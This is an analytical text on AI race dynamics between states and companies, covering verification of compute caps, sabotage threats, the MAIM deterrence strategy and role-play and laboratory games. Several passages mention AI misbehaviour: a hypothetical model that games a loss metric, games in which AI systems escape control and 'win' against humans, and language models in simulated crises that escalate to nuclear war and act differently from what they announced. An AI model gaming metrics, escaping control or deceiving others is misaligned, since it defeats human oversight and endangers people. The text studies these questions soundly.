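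Companies could also manipulate the measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that is very capable but never writes the letter Z. Its measured loss would be infinite, because it would assign zero probability to any text containing that letter. Auditors would spot this trick, but subtler ones might be hard to distinguish from legitimate changes in how a company trains its models.

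Larsen and colleagues worry more that a company obeying the limit can keep discovering better training methods without using them, and could then advance very quickly if it broke the deal. The longer the limit lasts, the more a company could gain by breaking it and the less time rivals would have to respond. A cap on capabilities research has the same problem, since a company could move its chips back to that research. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit on loss, preferably together with a limit on research into better training methods.

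### Checking chips and data centres

Governments are unlikely to let a rival state's inspectors have the same access to their AI companies as employees do. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), which analyses several possible agreements, notes that whether states can reach a deal may depend on whether they can check compliance with it.

Computing power is the most promising thing to check. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that it is measurable and that only a few companies have enough to build the most advanced systems. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared data centres were doing what their owners said and that there were no large undeclared ones. Checking declared centres requires technology that can confirm how a company trained a model without copying the model, and much of this technology is still unbuilt or untested. Large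 undeclared centres are easier to find than chips scattered among many small sites.

Inspectors could count every chip and still not detect better algorithms. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, studied 36 innovations behind two leading models and doubts that caps on computing power alone would stop such progress. A state could therefore obey a cap and still pull ahead by improving its algorithms, and its rival might mistake this for cheating.

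### Proving compliance without giving away secrets

The more evidence a developer provides, the more its rivals may learn. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Anthropic therefore shows this information to evaluators, who publish their conclusions.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tested this arrangement in November 2026. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and published its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) objects that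 the public received the conclusions without the evidence for them.

Anthropic's reason is good if the details would help others race, but the same cuts also protect its commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell which purpose a particular cut serves. This matters less for checking a deal than for judging risk. Arbor needs to know reliably whether Beacon has broken the cap, not how Beacon trains its models, and an evaluator Arbor trusts can tell it that without sharing the evidence. Ding's result supports a similar division for warnings, with the details going confidentially to the people who can fix the problem.

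A leader has more to lose from inspection than a laggard because its secrets are worth more, but sharing some knowledge can also be part of a deal. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the international nuclear agency, models a pact in which a laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact is self-enforcing as long as the laggard values continued access to the leader's discoveries more than the chance to catch up.

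Inspections between states also reveal where the data centres are and how they are protected. A government that expects an attack may therefore refuse inspections even if it intends to keep the deal, and its rival then cannot tell whether it is cheating.

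## Threats of sanctions, sabotage and force

A government that cannot confirm a rival's restraint may try to compel it by threatening to cut off the rival's supply of chips, sabotage its AI projects or bomb its data centres. These measures can take away what the rival gains by racing, whereas racing in return may come too late to do so. But they usually hurt both sides, so the rival may not believe the threats.

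### Which threats a rival will believe

In this invented example, one state leads in AI and a laggard demands that the leader stop its most advanced project. The leader decides whether to stop, and the laggard then decides how to respond. Each pair of payoffs lists the leader's first.

```
Leader stops                               5, 10
Leader continues
 ├─ Laggard does nothing                  10,  2
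 ├─ Laggard bombs the data centres       -10, -2
 └─ Laggard sabotages the project          3,  7
```

If the laggard has no means of sabotage, its threat to bomb fails for the same reason as the government's threat to revoke Beacon's permit. The laggard would get −2 by bombing and 2 by doing nothing, so the leader continues, even though being bombed would hurt the leader far more than stopping.

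Sabotage does less damage, but the threat of it is more credible. If the leader continued the project, the laggard would get 7 by sabotaging it and 2 by doing nothing, so it would choose sabotage. The leader would then get 3, but it gets 5 by stopping, so it stops.

This assumes sabotage always works. If an attempt lowers the laggard's payoff by 3 whether or not it succeeds, the outcome depends on the chance of success.

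| Chance that sabotage works | Laggard's response if the leader continues | Leader's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Below 37.5% | Does nothing | Continues |
| 37.5% to 71% | Attempts sabotage | Continues anyway |
| Above 71% | Attempts sabotage | Stops |

In the middle range, the threat is credible but doesn't deter, so the sabotage takes place. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds sabotage in a single-round model of the United States and China. The two economies grow fastest if both states cooperate, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Repeating the game worsens the outcome, as does adding decisive new weapons or the option of a pre-emptive strike. The states can cooperate against the spread of the technology when the model includes accumulating risks such as misuse and loss of control.

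A state can also make a threat believable, even when carrying it out would hurt the state itself, by ensuring that backing down would hurt it too. Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment* (1966), contrasts Churchill's promise that the British would fight on the beaches with Britain's declaration of war over Poland. Nobody thought Churchill had to calculate whether to defend Britain, but going to war for Poland was a choice, and a threat to fight by choice can look like a bluff.

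Suppose the laggard has publicly promised its allies that it will bomb the data centres, and would lose 5 in standing if it didn't. Doing nothing is now worth −3 to it and bombing −2, so the laggard would bomb. A leader that understands this stops. But if the leader misreads the threat, or can't make its companies stop in time, the laggard starts a war that both states wanted to avoid.

### Why a state might attack before it falls behind

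Because war destroys lives and resources, two states can usually find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why rational leaders sometimes fight anyway. One reason is that each side has private information about its strength or resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it. Another is that one side can't trust the other to keep the settlement.

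A state that is about to be overtaken faces this second problem, as Arbor did when it had to choose between forcing a confrontation and letting Beacon grow stronger. Fearon argues that a shift in power leads to preventive war only because the rising state can't bind itself to treat the declining state well later.

A simple condition shows when attacking pays. Let V be the value of the laggard's present position and L the value of its position if the rival wins the AI race. Left alone, the rival wins with probability p. An attack costs the laggard K and stops the rival's project with probability a. Waiting is worth

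(1 − p)V + pL.

Attacking secures V with probability a, and otherwise leaves the laggard where waiting would have left it, minus the cost K. So attacking is better if

a × p × (V − L) > K.

If V is 100, L is 20, p is 0.5 and a is 0.6, the left-hand side is 24, so the laggard attacks if attacking costs it less than 24. If the rival could guarantee the laggard a position worth 60 after the rival wins, the left-hand side would fall to 12. An enforceable guarantee would therefore prevent the attack for any cost between 12 and 24.

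The laggard may also have to decide quickly. If the rival is about to disperse its data centres, the chance of a successful attack will soon fall from 0.6 to 0.2, and the benefit of attacking from 24 to 8. If the laggard waits for better evidence about the rival's progress, it may lose the chance to act on it. But RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* points out that leaders may not want to take a great risk when they don't know how large or how close the danger is.

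Fearon has since applied this kind of reasoning to AI in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Fearon argues that winning the race would give a state only limited power over a nuclear-armed rival. Disarming the rival would require thousands of untested steps to all work, and the rival could respond by using decoys or hiding its weapons. The United States has a vastly larger economy and arsenal than North Korea but hasn't been able to make it give up its nuclear weapons. If Fearon is right, L is not far below V for China or the United States, and attacking either would bring enormous losses. Fearon concludes that fear of a rival's lead justifies neither an intense arms race nor a pre-emptive attack.

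Karl Mueller points out in the same volume that leaders' decisions depend on what they believe about AI, even if those beliefs are wrong, so this argument doesn't settle what they will do. Fearon also takes no position on whether AI systems could become a threat. A nuclear arsenal may deter a rival government, but it offers no protection against an AI that the rival has lost control of.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

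The best-known strategy built on these fears is *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), by an AI safety researcher, a former chief executive of Google and the founder of the AI data company Scale AI. It argues that no great power would let a rival gain a monopoly on superintelligence, because the rival could either use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Other states would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and the threat of sabotage would deter any state from trying to gain a monopoly. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and argues that it already describes the situation between the AI superpowers.

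Sabotage is plausible because a leading AI project is hard to protect. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building data centres deep underground would take three to five times as long as building ordinary ones and cost several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still disrupt them.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that the threat would keep the peace only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it. States would also need a shared idea of which projects are unacceptable, so that nobody attacks data centres that only run ordinary services. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree on a ladder of responses, from spying through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres. A state that suffered a cyberattack would then be less likely to mistake it for the start of a war. They also want data centres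 to be far from cities.

Some of these conditions require cooperation. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a similar understanding that neither side will fortify its data centres. They also expect states to accept inspections because of the threat of sabotage, since inspections would show rivals there was nothing to attack. They see the standoff as a temporary way to give states time to develop such checks.

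States have sabotaged rivals' weapons programmes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists Allied operations against Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea. But these cases are weak evidence that sabotage could restrain a superpower. Germany and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and North Korea built an arsenal anyway. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It didn't do so, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

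### What critics say

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) restates and extends an early critique by RAND researchers, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). Mazarr doubts that the threat is credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues had emphasised cyberattacks and thought that physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. The attacker has less to lose from a cyberattack, so a threat to launch one is easier to believe. But cyberattacks must also be reliable enough to deter, and a state can't easily prove that its attacks would work, because revealing how it would break into a rival's systems would help the rival keep it out.

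It is also unclear when a state should attack. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and at different times in different fields. A government could then get close to a forbidden capability without taking any step that seemed to justify an attack, which strategists call salami tactics. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about the point at which AI systems take over AI research and improve their successors without people. This would be a clearer line if it happened suddenly, but researchers may hand over their work gradually.

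Without a clear line for what would trigger an attack, each side would watch the other anxiously and might attack on a mistaken report. Rehman and colleagues warn of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and colleagues would reduce this danger with inspections and an agreed ladder of responses, but those require some trust, and the threat seems necessary because trust is lacking. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked might also be able to block the attack, so each side has a reason to hurry and to hide its progress.

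Mazarr also objects to the Cold War comparison. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could destroy the other's ability to retaliate, so striking first gained nothing. MAIM depends on each side being able and willing to strike first. *Against racing to AGI* is more favourable to this kind of deterrence, which it prefers to a race because the threat slows both sides. But it warns that better defences against spies and hackers could leave missiles as the only workable threat, which would be dangerously unstable.

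The critics would rather make AI projects hard to attack. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China disperse and protect their systems, improve their intelligence about each other, keep up in AI development, and promise not to attack each other's AI projects. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict through resilience.

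The two strategies therefore differ on whether data centres should be protected. In the condition for a preventive attack, protection lowers *a*, the chance that the attack succeeds, so it makes war less tempting. It also removes a check on a state that is trying to dominate the rest. Protection is the better policy if AI advances gradually and no lead is decisive. If one project could suddenly overtake everyone, a state would have no last resort once its rival's data centres were safe from attack, so it might attack before the defences were complete.

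### Using the threat to support an agreement

According to Fudenberg and Koh, *Superintelligence Strategy* and the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) both outline how a threat to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres might sustain cooperation between the United States and China.

Such a threat could help where ordinary retaliation is weakest, when a breach might win the race. In the earlier example, restraint was worth 30, and the deal failed if cheating was too likely to produce a decisive lead. Suppose a secret project would win outright 60 per cent of the time if nobody interfered, and that stopping it leads to a permanent race. The table shows how often sabotage would have to succeed for the deal to hold.

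| Value of a decisive lead | Chance of successful sabotage needed |
|---|---|
| 50 | 26% |
| 100 | 67% |
| 200 | 84% |

Even unreliable sabotage is enough to support the deal when the prize is modest, but a state would cheat for a very large prize unless it expected sabotage to succeed almost every time.

An agreement also makes the threat of sabotage more workable. If two states agree to cap computing power, both know what counts as a breach, and inspectors can look for one. The victim also has less reason to pardon a cheat than under grim trigger, because sabotage takes away the cheat's lead. But a false alarm does more harm, since a mistaken attack is harder to reverse than a mistaken return to racing. A deal that relies on sabotage therefore needs stronger evidence of a breach before anyone acts.

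### Chips and markets

Economic threats are less dangerous than threats of sabotage or force. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. Export controls can slow a rival directly, and a government can also offer to lift them in return for restraint, but these two uses can conflict.

Export controls give a rival a reason to hold back only if the government imposing them would want to keep them while the rival races and lift them once it stops. Suppose controls cost the seller's country 1 per turn in lost sales, and slowing the rival is worth 2 to that country if the rival is racing but only 0.5 if it is already holding back. The government would keep the controls on a racing rival and lift them for a restrained one, so the rival can believe both the threat and the offer. If slowing the rival were worth 3 whatever it did, the government would never want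 to lift the controls, and the rival would gain nothing by holding back.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare advanced chips to enriched uranium. They want governments to track every chip, mainly to keep chips from terrorists and small hostile states, a goal that governments are unlikely to trade away. On this view, the United States and China have a common interest in controlling chips, as the United States and the Soviet Union had in controlling nuclear material.

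Once a rival has bought a large stock of chips, the seller can no longer threaten to withhold them. Selling in small batches preserves some of the seller's leverage. Chips that need regular authorisation to keep working would do the same, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest them as a defence against smuggling. However, a state that relied on such chips would have a strong reason to develop its own, so using the threat often would weaken it.

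Exclusion from markets puts similar pressure on companies. In Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that ordinary arms control works badly for AI, because military and civilian systems are so alike that inspectors would have to look into a state's military and economic secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for instance through special hardware or watermarks. Companies would join because governments would pay more for approved systems and might shut other suppliers out of valuable markets. As with trade penalties on states outside a treaty, the threat of exclusion is most credible when members can easily buy what they need from one another. Rivals could then tell which systems were military, but the proposal wouldn't by itself slow either side down.

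### How threats escalate in simulated crises

Some exercises suggest that the fear of falling behind makes people more aggressive. In the role-play game Intelligence Rising, governments that think they are losing sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI, according to Axios. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises about the arrival of AGI. Participants who thought being first would bring a large advantage recommended a more aggressive American response, which would require bypassing the government's usual procedures. These players faced no real war, and their choices depended on what they or the organisers assumed about AI.

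*AI Arms and Influence* provides more detailed evidence, though its players are language models. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 nuclear crises as the leaders of rival powers. Each turn, both players announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war.

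Nuclear threats and attacks seldom made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions, and after 18 per cent of those that involved using nuclear weapons. No player chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The closest any player came was returning to the starting position, which made up about 7 per cent of choices.

GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline and lost all of them. In games with a deadline, it won 75 per cent of the time, and its median peak level of escalation rose from 175 to 900 on a scale where 1,000 is full nuclear war. Opponents that had learned to expect restraint did not anticipate the change. A state that thinks a rival is months from superintelligence faces a similar deadline, so its past restraint may be a poor guide to what it will do. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines,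 so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

Believable threats didn't reliably keep the peace. Two copies of Claude, which generally believed each other's threats, used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and their game ended by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, but they went 40 turns without using nuclear weapons. The outcome depended on what each player expected the other to do. Each model played only one game against itself, so these results illustrate the point more than they establish it.

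These results are a poor basis for predicting how governments would behave. At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, while no government has used one since 1945. The models faced no real consequences, and the games rewarded winning. Some scenarios also told players that they might not get another chance, so it is unsurprising that the models produced arguments for acting before the balance of power shifted.

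The simulation is more useful for showing how accidents can defeat a careful threat. In 86 per cent of games, it replaced at least one action with a more extreme one, and only the player who had chosen the action knew this was an accident. GPT-5.2 twice ended up in full nuclear war this way after choosing a less extreme action, in one case strikes that it described as strictly limited to military targets. Sabotage of AI projects would create a similar problem. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs often turn out unpredictably, which helps an attacker hide. A state whose training run failed might therefore blame a rival for its own engineers' mistake and retaliate.

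## What happens when people role-play the AI race

Payne's simulated leaders were language models, but people have also played the leaders in an AI race. The best-documented exercise is Intelligence Rising. Its inventor, Shahar Avin, got the idea from a three-person role-play in 2017 that "did not end well", according to the *Intelligence Rising* page by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge.

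### How Intelligence Rising works

Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. A session lasts about four hours and usually has four to twelve players. Each turn represents two years.

After negotiating, each team chooses two policy actions and decides which AI projects its researchers will work on. A policy action can be almost anything, from bribing a rival's engineers to blockading Taiwan, but the limit of two means a government worried about an election has less attention left for AI. Teams can keep their actions or their research secret. A facilitator resolves all the teams' choices at once, often using dice.

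Teams have a budget and soft, hard (military) and cyber power. Their research advances through four levels, and the highest is AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Along the way, new products cause problems such as disinformation, which reduce global stability unless someone deals with them.

Each team has its own ways to win, but all the teams can lose together. A team that deploys the most advanced AI rolls dice to find out whether the system is safe. Several teams often deploy on the final turn, and one unsafe system spoils the outcome for everyone. If each system had an 80 per cent chance of being safe, the chance that all of them were safe would be 64 per cent with two systems and 51 per cent with three.

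### What recurred in 43 games

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most players belonged to existing groups at universities, think tanks, AI companies and insurers. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. In at least 25 games, most players worked in, or were training for, AI development or governance.

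The lessons come from the games' three facilitators, who all helped design the game and write the study. They had filled in report forms for only 17 games. Each listed the patterns they remembered, and a fourth author then led a session in which they grouped and discussed their answers. The study therefore describes patterns that seemed common to the three facilitators and gives few counts.

Companies almost always raced each other when their research was public. They poached each other's staff and favoured projects that would speed up later research. In most games, governments also raced through companies by funding them, buying their services or forming partnerships with them. In a large minority of games, governments competed directly, often by nationalising a company, because companies were better at AI research. The Chinese government and its company often planned their turns at the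 same table, although the rules made them separate teams. American companies usually sided with their government too, but they wanted favours such as light regulation in return, and they deceived it more often.

Companies spent a lot of time telling governments how important AI safety was, but those trying to build the most advanced AI put most of their own research into capabilities. They left safety until the end, then tried to get governments to share the cost. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered a team the option to delay deployment because of safety concerns. No team took it, although many players knew the risks well. Players sometimes agreed to pause earlier, before anyone had built a system that advanced, and those games often went better.

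Good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate. Avin and colleagues noticed this in the earliest versions of the game, where cooperation was easier if it began early or if players saw a common threat, such as a dangerous technology nearing completion. The rules explain part of this result. Safety research improves a team's chance of a safe roll, and war destroys data centres and safety research, so a group that works together has better odds.

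Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to build the technology jointly. When one did, the facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it would comply or defect. Cheating was easier if the parties had put little effort into verification. Usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity defected. This fits the theory, since a late breach is hard to punish, but the facilitator's question may also have given players the idea of cheating.

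Many governments started negotiating seriously only when someone was about to deploy the most advanced AI, and they usually ran out of time. In quite a few games, the runner-up then attacked the leader. Theft of AI models or research secrets was one of the most common events. Often one side led in AI research and the other in cyber power, so a successful theft on the last turn could change who was ahead. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that because rivals could see military build-ups, these were less destabilising than cyber build-ups.

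The facilitators came away from these games more worried about war between the United States and China. They came to believe that an agreement should guarantee the independence of whichever side loses the race. This would make a state that is falling behind less tempted to attack, as in Fearon's account of preventive war. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to stop the winner from breaking the guarantee.

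Players generally portrayed China as steadier than the United States and at least as careful about safety. When a Republican president replaced a Democrat, existing agreements tended to collapse, although this depended on how the players portrayed the new president. Most players came from Europe and North America, so these patterns are better evidence of how educated Westerners imagine the two governments than of how those governments would behave.

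### A treaty that fell apart

The facilitator and players of one online game later wrote an account of it. The five players had met through an AI safety training programme. Two played the United States, and one each played China, Tencent and Alphabet. A team could win by staying at least three points ahead of every other team in one kind of power for a whole round. China started with 5 points of cyber power and the United States with 4.

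China's player had played before and expected the others to be kind people who cared about making AI safe. The player planned to seem open to cooperation while secretly building up cyber power. In public, China said it was worried about the rapid growth in AI capabilities. It asked Alphabet and the United States to share their technology in return for responsible behaviour.

The United States responded by proposing a treaty, which took six years of game time to negotiate. The players called it the Singapore Agreement, after the voice channel they had used. The United States would stop Alphabet from doing research that made AI more capable, China would do the same with Tencent, and all safety research would be public. But the treaty had no arbiter and gave governments no reliable way to check on one another. It also left out companies that no player controlled, such as OpenAI, and these kept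 advancing.

One draft also required China to sign a no-hacking agreement and give up a point of cyber power. During a rushed round of talks, the United States asked China to post an amended version. China's player left that line out, and the United States signed without noticing.

China's cyber power eventually grew so large that China was close to winning. To prevent this, the United States privately agreed not to intervene while Alphabet researched autonomous cyber weapons in breach of the treaty. Alphabet went further and began the last stage of research towards artificial general intelligence. Its player reasoned that if someone was going to build it, it should be the company that had done the most safety work. The player meant to keep this secret but misunderstood the rules, and everyone found out. The United States had already used both of its actions for the turn, and its players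 did nothing in the two minutes they had to respond.

The breach caused chaos in the United States and helped a populist win the presidential election. When China attacked Alphabet's headquarters and servers, the new president responded with nuclear weapons. Alphabet, which had lost nearly all its researchers, tried but failed to complete its system. China then spent years checking a different kind of advanced AI, deployed it safely and used it to impose communist rule on the world.

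China and Alphabet had both worked against the spirit of the treaty, but only Alphabet appeared to have broken it. The treaty lacked a clause that China's secret build-up would have violated, which made the attack on Alphabet much easier to justify. Alphabet's player was shocked by how quickly the punishment came, because nobody had punished the companies outside the treaty for similar research. Punishing Alphabet also weakened the United States, so China had no reason to forgive the breach.

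The facilitator influenced the ending too. China's player had been considering only anonymous cyberattacks until the facilitator privately mentioned that other countries would condone military force. The scoring also discouraged compromise, since either one team won or everyone lost. One of the American players later wished they had let China win rather than risk disaster for everyone. The player had begun to think this during the game but thought that acting on it would spoil the competition. Real governments could share the gains from a deal, so they may have more reason to keep one than these players did.

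### A pause led by the leader or by the follower

The AI Futures Project runs a similar exercise that begins much closer to the end of the race. According to its *About Us* page, the usual game opens in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that can program better than any person and China has stolen a copy. The game takes about four hours with 8 to 14 people. In the session Adler describes, each half-hour round represented a few months, and one player represented everyone working on AI safety. The group has run more than 30 games, and most end with superintelligence. All of the games include cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few include a third world war.

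A participant in two of the group's games has compared them. In one, the American government was more competent and more worried about losing control of AI than the organisers expect the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the other, the Chinese government was the competent and worried one, and it also wanted to prevent American dominance. It couldn't get a pause, and the AI systems won easily.

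The participant attributes the difference to what each country could do without a deal. The United States had more computing power and could expect to win the race if it accepted some risk of losing control. China therefore had reason to accept almost any American offer that gave it a share of the future. When China made a counterproposal, even Brazil, an economic partner, wouldn't support it for fear of opposing the United States. In the second game, the leader didn't care about the danger, so China had nothing to offer it.

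An invented example shows why the leader's view of the danger matters so much. Suppose a safe future is worth 100 in total. If the two countries race, the leader has a 90% chance of winning it and the follower has a 10% chance, unless a disaster leaves both with nothing. A joint pause prevents disaster, but the delay reduces the total they can divide to 95. Each country will accept a deal only if it gets at least as much as it expects from racing.

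| Who thinks a race has a 30% chance of disaster | Least the leader will accept | Least the follower will accept | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 63 | 7 | Yes |
| Only the leader | 63 | 10 | Yes |
| Only the follower | 90 | 7 | No |
| Neither | 90 | 10 | No |

The follower's fear hardly changes the result, because the follower expects so little from the race. The follower could change it more by convincing the leader of the danger or by catching up. If the two countries were equally likely to win, an unworried rival would accept 50 and a worried one 35, so a deal would be possible again.

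This comparison rests on only two games. China also had little time to act in the second game, which began about nine months before superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thought China could have done better by pressing harder for a deal early on.

An attack meant to slow a race could also make the fight over chip factories fiercer. In the second game, missile strikes destroyed much of the world's computing power. Taiwan became more important because each month of its chip production now added more relative to what was left.

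### Judging what a rival can do

In these games, a facilitator tells the players how far AI has advanced, while a real government has to rely on spies and on companies with products to sell. Predd and colleagues built this problem into Two Moonshots, an exercise that RAND ran six times. A facilitator played the national security adviser and chaired a meeting in which participants advised the US president.

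In the first turn, American intelligence agencies reported that China's Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company told the government that its system had passed a performance threshold that the company equated with AGI, and asked for direct government support.

Participants had to decide whether to believe either claim. China's timetable would matter only if its engineers could meet it, and the company had an obvious reason to exaggerate. Participants wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly and to work out whether being first would bring a lasting advantage.

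Participants' advice depended on which danger they took more seriously. Those most worried about falling behind wanted to hinder China or speed up American companies. Participants often suggested more investment and looser energy regulations, and sometimes giving companies access to classified data. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. Two advisers could therefore read the same report and disagree about whether to race or negotiate, much as different estimates of the prize and the danger turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

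The exercise tested only one side's reasoning, because participants could recommend an understanding with China but there was no Chinese team to accept or reject it. When Rich Girven described the programme, RAND had run its nine scenarios, including Two Moonshots, a total of 52 times. Girven says the programme's goal is "not prediction but preparedness". It has since grown to hundreds of simulations, according to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*.

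### Weighing the results

Nobody has run enough of these games under controlled conditions to isolate what causes a deal to hold. The games of Intelligence Rising that had strong verification may also have had more trusting players or a kinder facilitator. The three facilitators regularly compared notes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be. The results also depend heavily on decisions that facilitators have to make quickly. In *thoughts on ai safety megagame design*, a player from an AI Futures game regrets that the game master had so little time to work out the effects of players' more creative strategies.

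Some common events may result from squeezing a long race into one afternoon. Players know when the session will end, which encourages late betrayals and wars. The designers of Intelligence Rising also made AI progress faster in the game than they expected in reality, so that players would experience dramatic change. To their dismay, they later found that real progress had largely kept up with the game.

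The players' backgrounds and the game itself could distort the results in either direction. People who worry about AI may be more willing than real executives to sign a safety agreement, which makes it striking that no team delayed deployment. But the players were also trying to portray ambitious companies, and a bad roll had no real consequences. So the share of games that ended in war or betrayal is a poor estimate of how likely these are in reality.

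Role-play is much better at finding weaknesses in a plan than at measuring the effect of a particular safeguard. A single game showed how a treaty could fail through a missing clause, a secret exemption and a company outside the deal. Negotiators could test a draft agreement by asking one team to get around it and another to catch them, and then fix whatever the first team exploited. To find out whether a particular kind of inspection reduces cheating, researchers would need many games that differ only in the inspections, and these are easier to run as simplified laboratory races.

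## How people and language models play simplified AI races

Three studies from 2026 use these simpler games. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han reduced an AI race to a repeated choice between safe and unsafe development, and paid people to play it in pairs. A month later, in *Humans Are More Diverse*, Phu-Hoa Pham, Fernández Domingos, Han and colleagues had language models play the same race. *GT-HarmBench*, by Pepijn Cobben and colleagues, tests language models on a single decision in each of 1,535 written scenarios, some of them about AI races.

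### The rules of the race

Each player represents a company racing for "technological supremacy". A safe move takes the company one step forward and an unsafe move takes it 1.5 steps. The race has a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasts nine rounds on average. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, and tied players split them.

A player who wins or ties may then suffer a setback and lose every point earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which that player was unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that the researchers set at 10, 60 or 90 per cent. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who was unsafe in half the rounds has a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

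Each round uses the payoffs from Han and colleagues' model, so an unsafe move always earns more than a safe one. Over the whole race, two players who always play safe can expect 59 points each, and two who always play unsafe can expect 68(1 − p) each, where p is each player's chance of a setback. The two scores are equal when p is 9/68, the break-even point of about 13 per cent mentioned earlier.

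A player who always plays unsafe against a safe rival wins the whole prize and has an expected score of 121.6(1 − p), while the rival gets 5.4. The table gives the expected scores for the three maximum risks.

| | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both safe** | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| **Unsafe against safe** | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| **Both unsafe** | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| **Safe against unsafe** | 5 | 5 | 5 |
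| **Game** | Deadlock | Stag hunt | Stag hunt |

If players had to choose one course for the whole race, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma only for maximum risks between about 13 and 51 per cent, and none of the three maximum risks is in that range.

But players can change course during the race, which makes unconditional safety easy to exploit. In a nine-round race against a rival who is always safe, a player who makes one unsafe move wins by half a step. Even when the maximum risk is 90 per cent, that move has only a 10 per cent chance of causing a setback, and raises the player's expected score from 59 to about 99. Fernández Domingos and Han found that always playing safe was never an equilibrium once players could also copy their rival's last move. At a maximum risk of 90 per cent, the only equilibrium was for both players to start safe and then copy each other's last move.

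### What people did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 340 finished. They received £2 plus a bonus of up to £5, and the 100-point prize was worth £2. After each round, players saw what their rival had done, each company's progress and the risk they had built up.

From the second round on, players were unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, and that choices in a separate gambling task would predict how safely they played. Neither prediction held. People's choices changed little as the risk rose, even though the expected score for two players who are always unsafe falls from 61 points at 10 per cent to 7 at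 90 per cent.

The higher rate at 10 per cent may not be an effect of risk either. The researchers added that condition later, and 69 per cent of its players were South African, compared with 23 and 43 per cent in the other two conditions. After they adjusted for nationality and other player characteristics, the difference could have been due to chance.

Players responded much less to payoffs than theory predicts. Pham and colleagues report that in an evolutionary model of the race, where players copy whoever scores well, play was unsafe 99, 98 and 2 per cent of the time at the three levels of risk. Fernández Domingos and Han got closest to the human results by assuming that players respond only weakly to differences in score and sometimes switch strategy at random.

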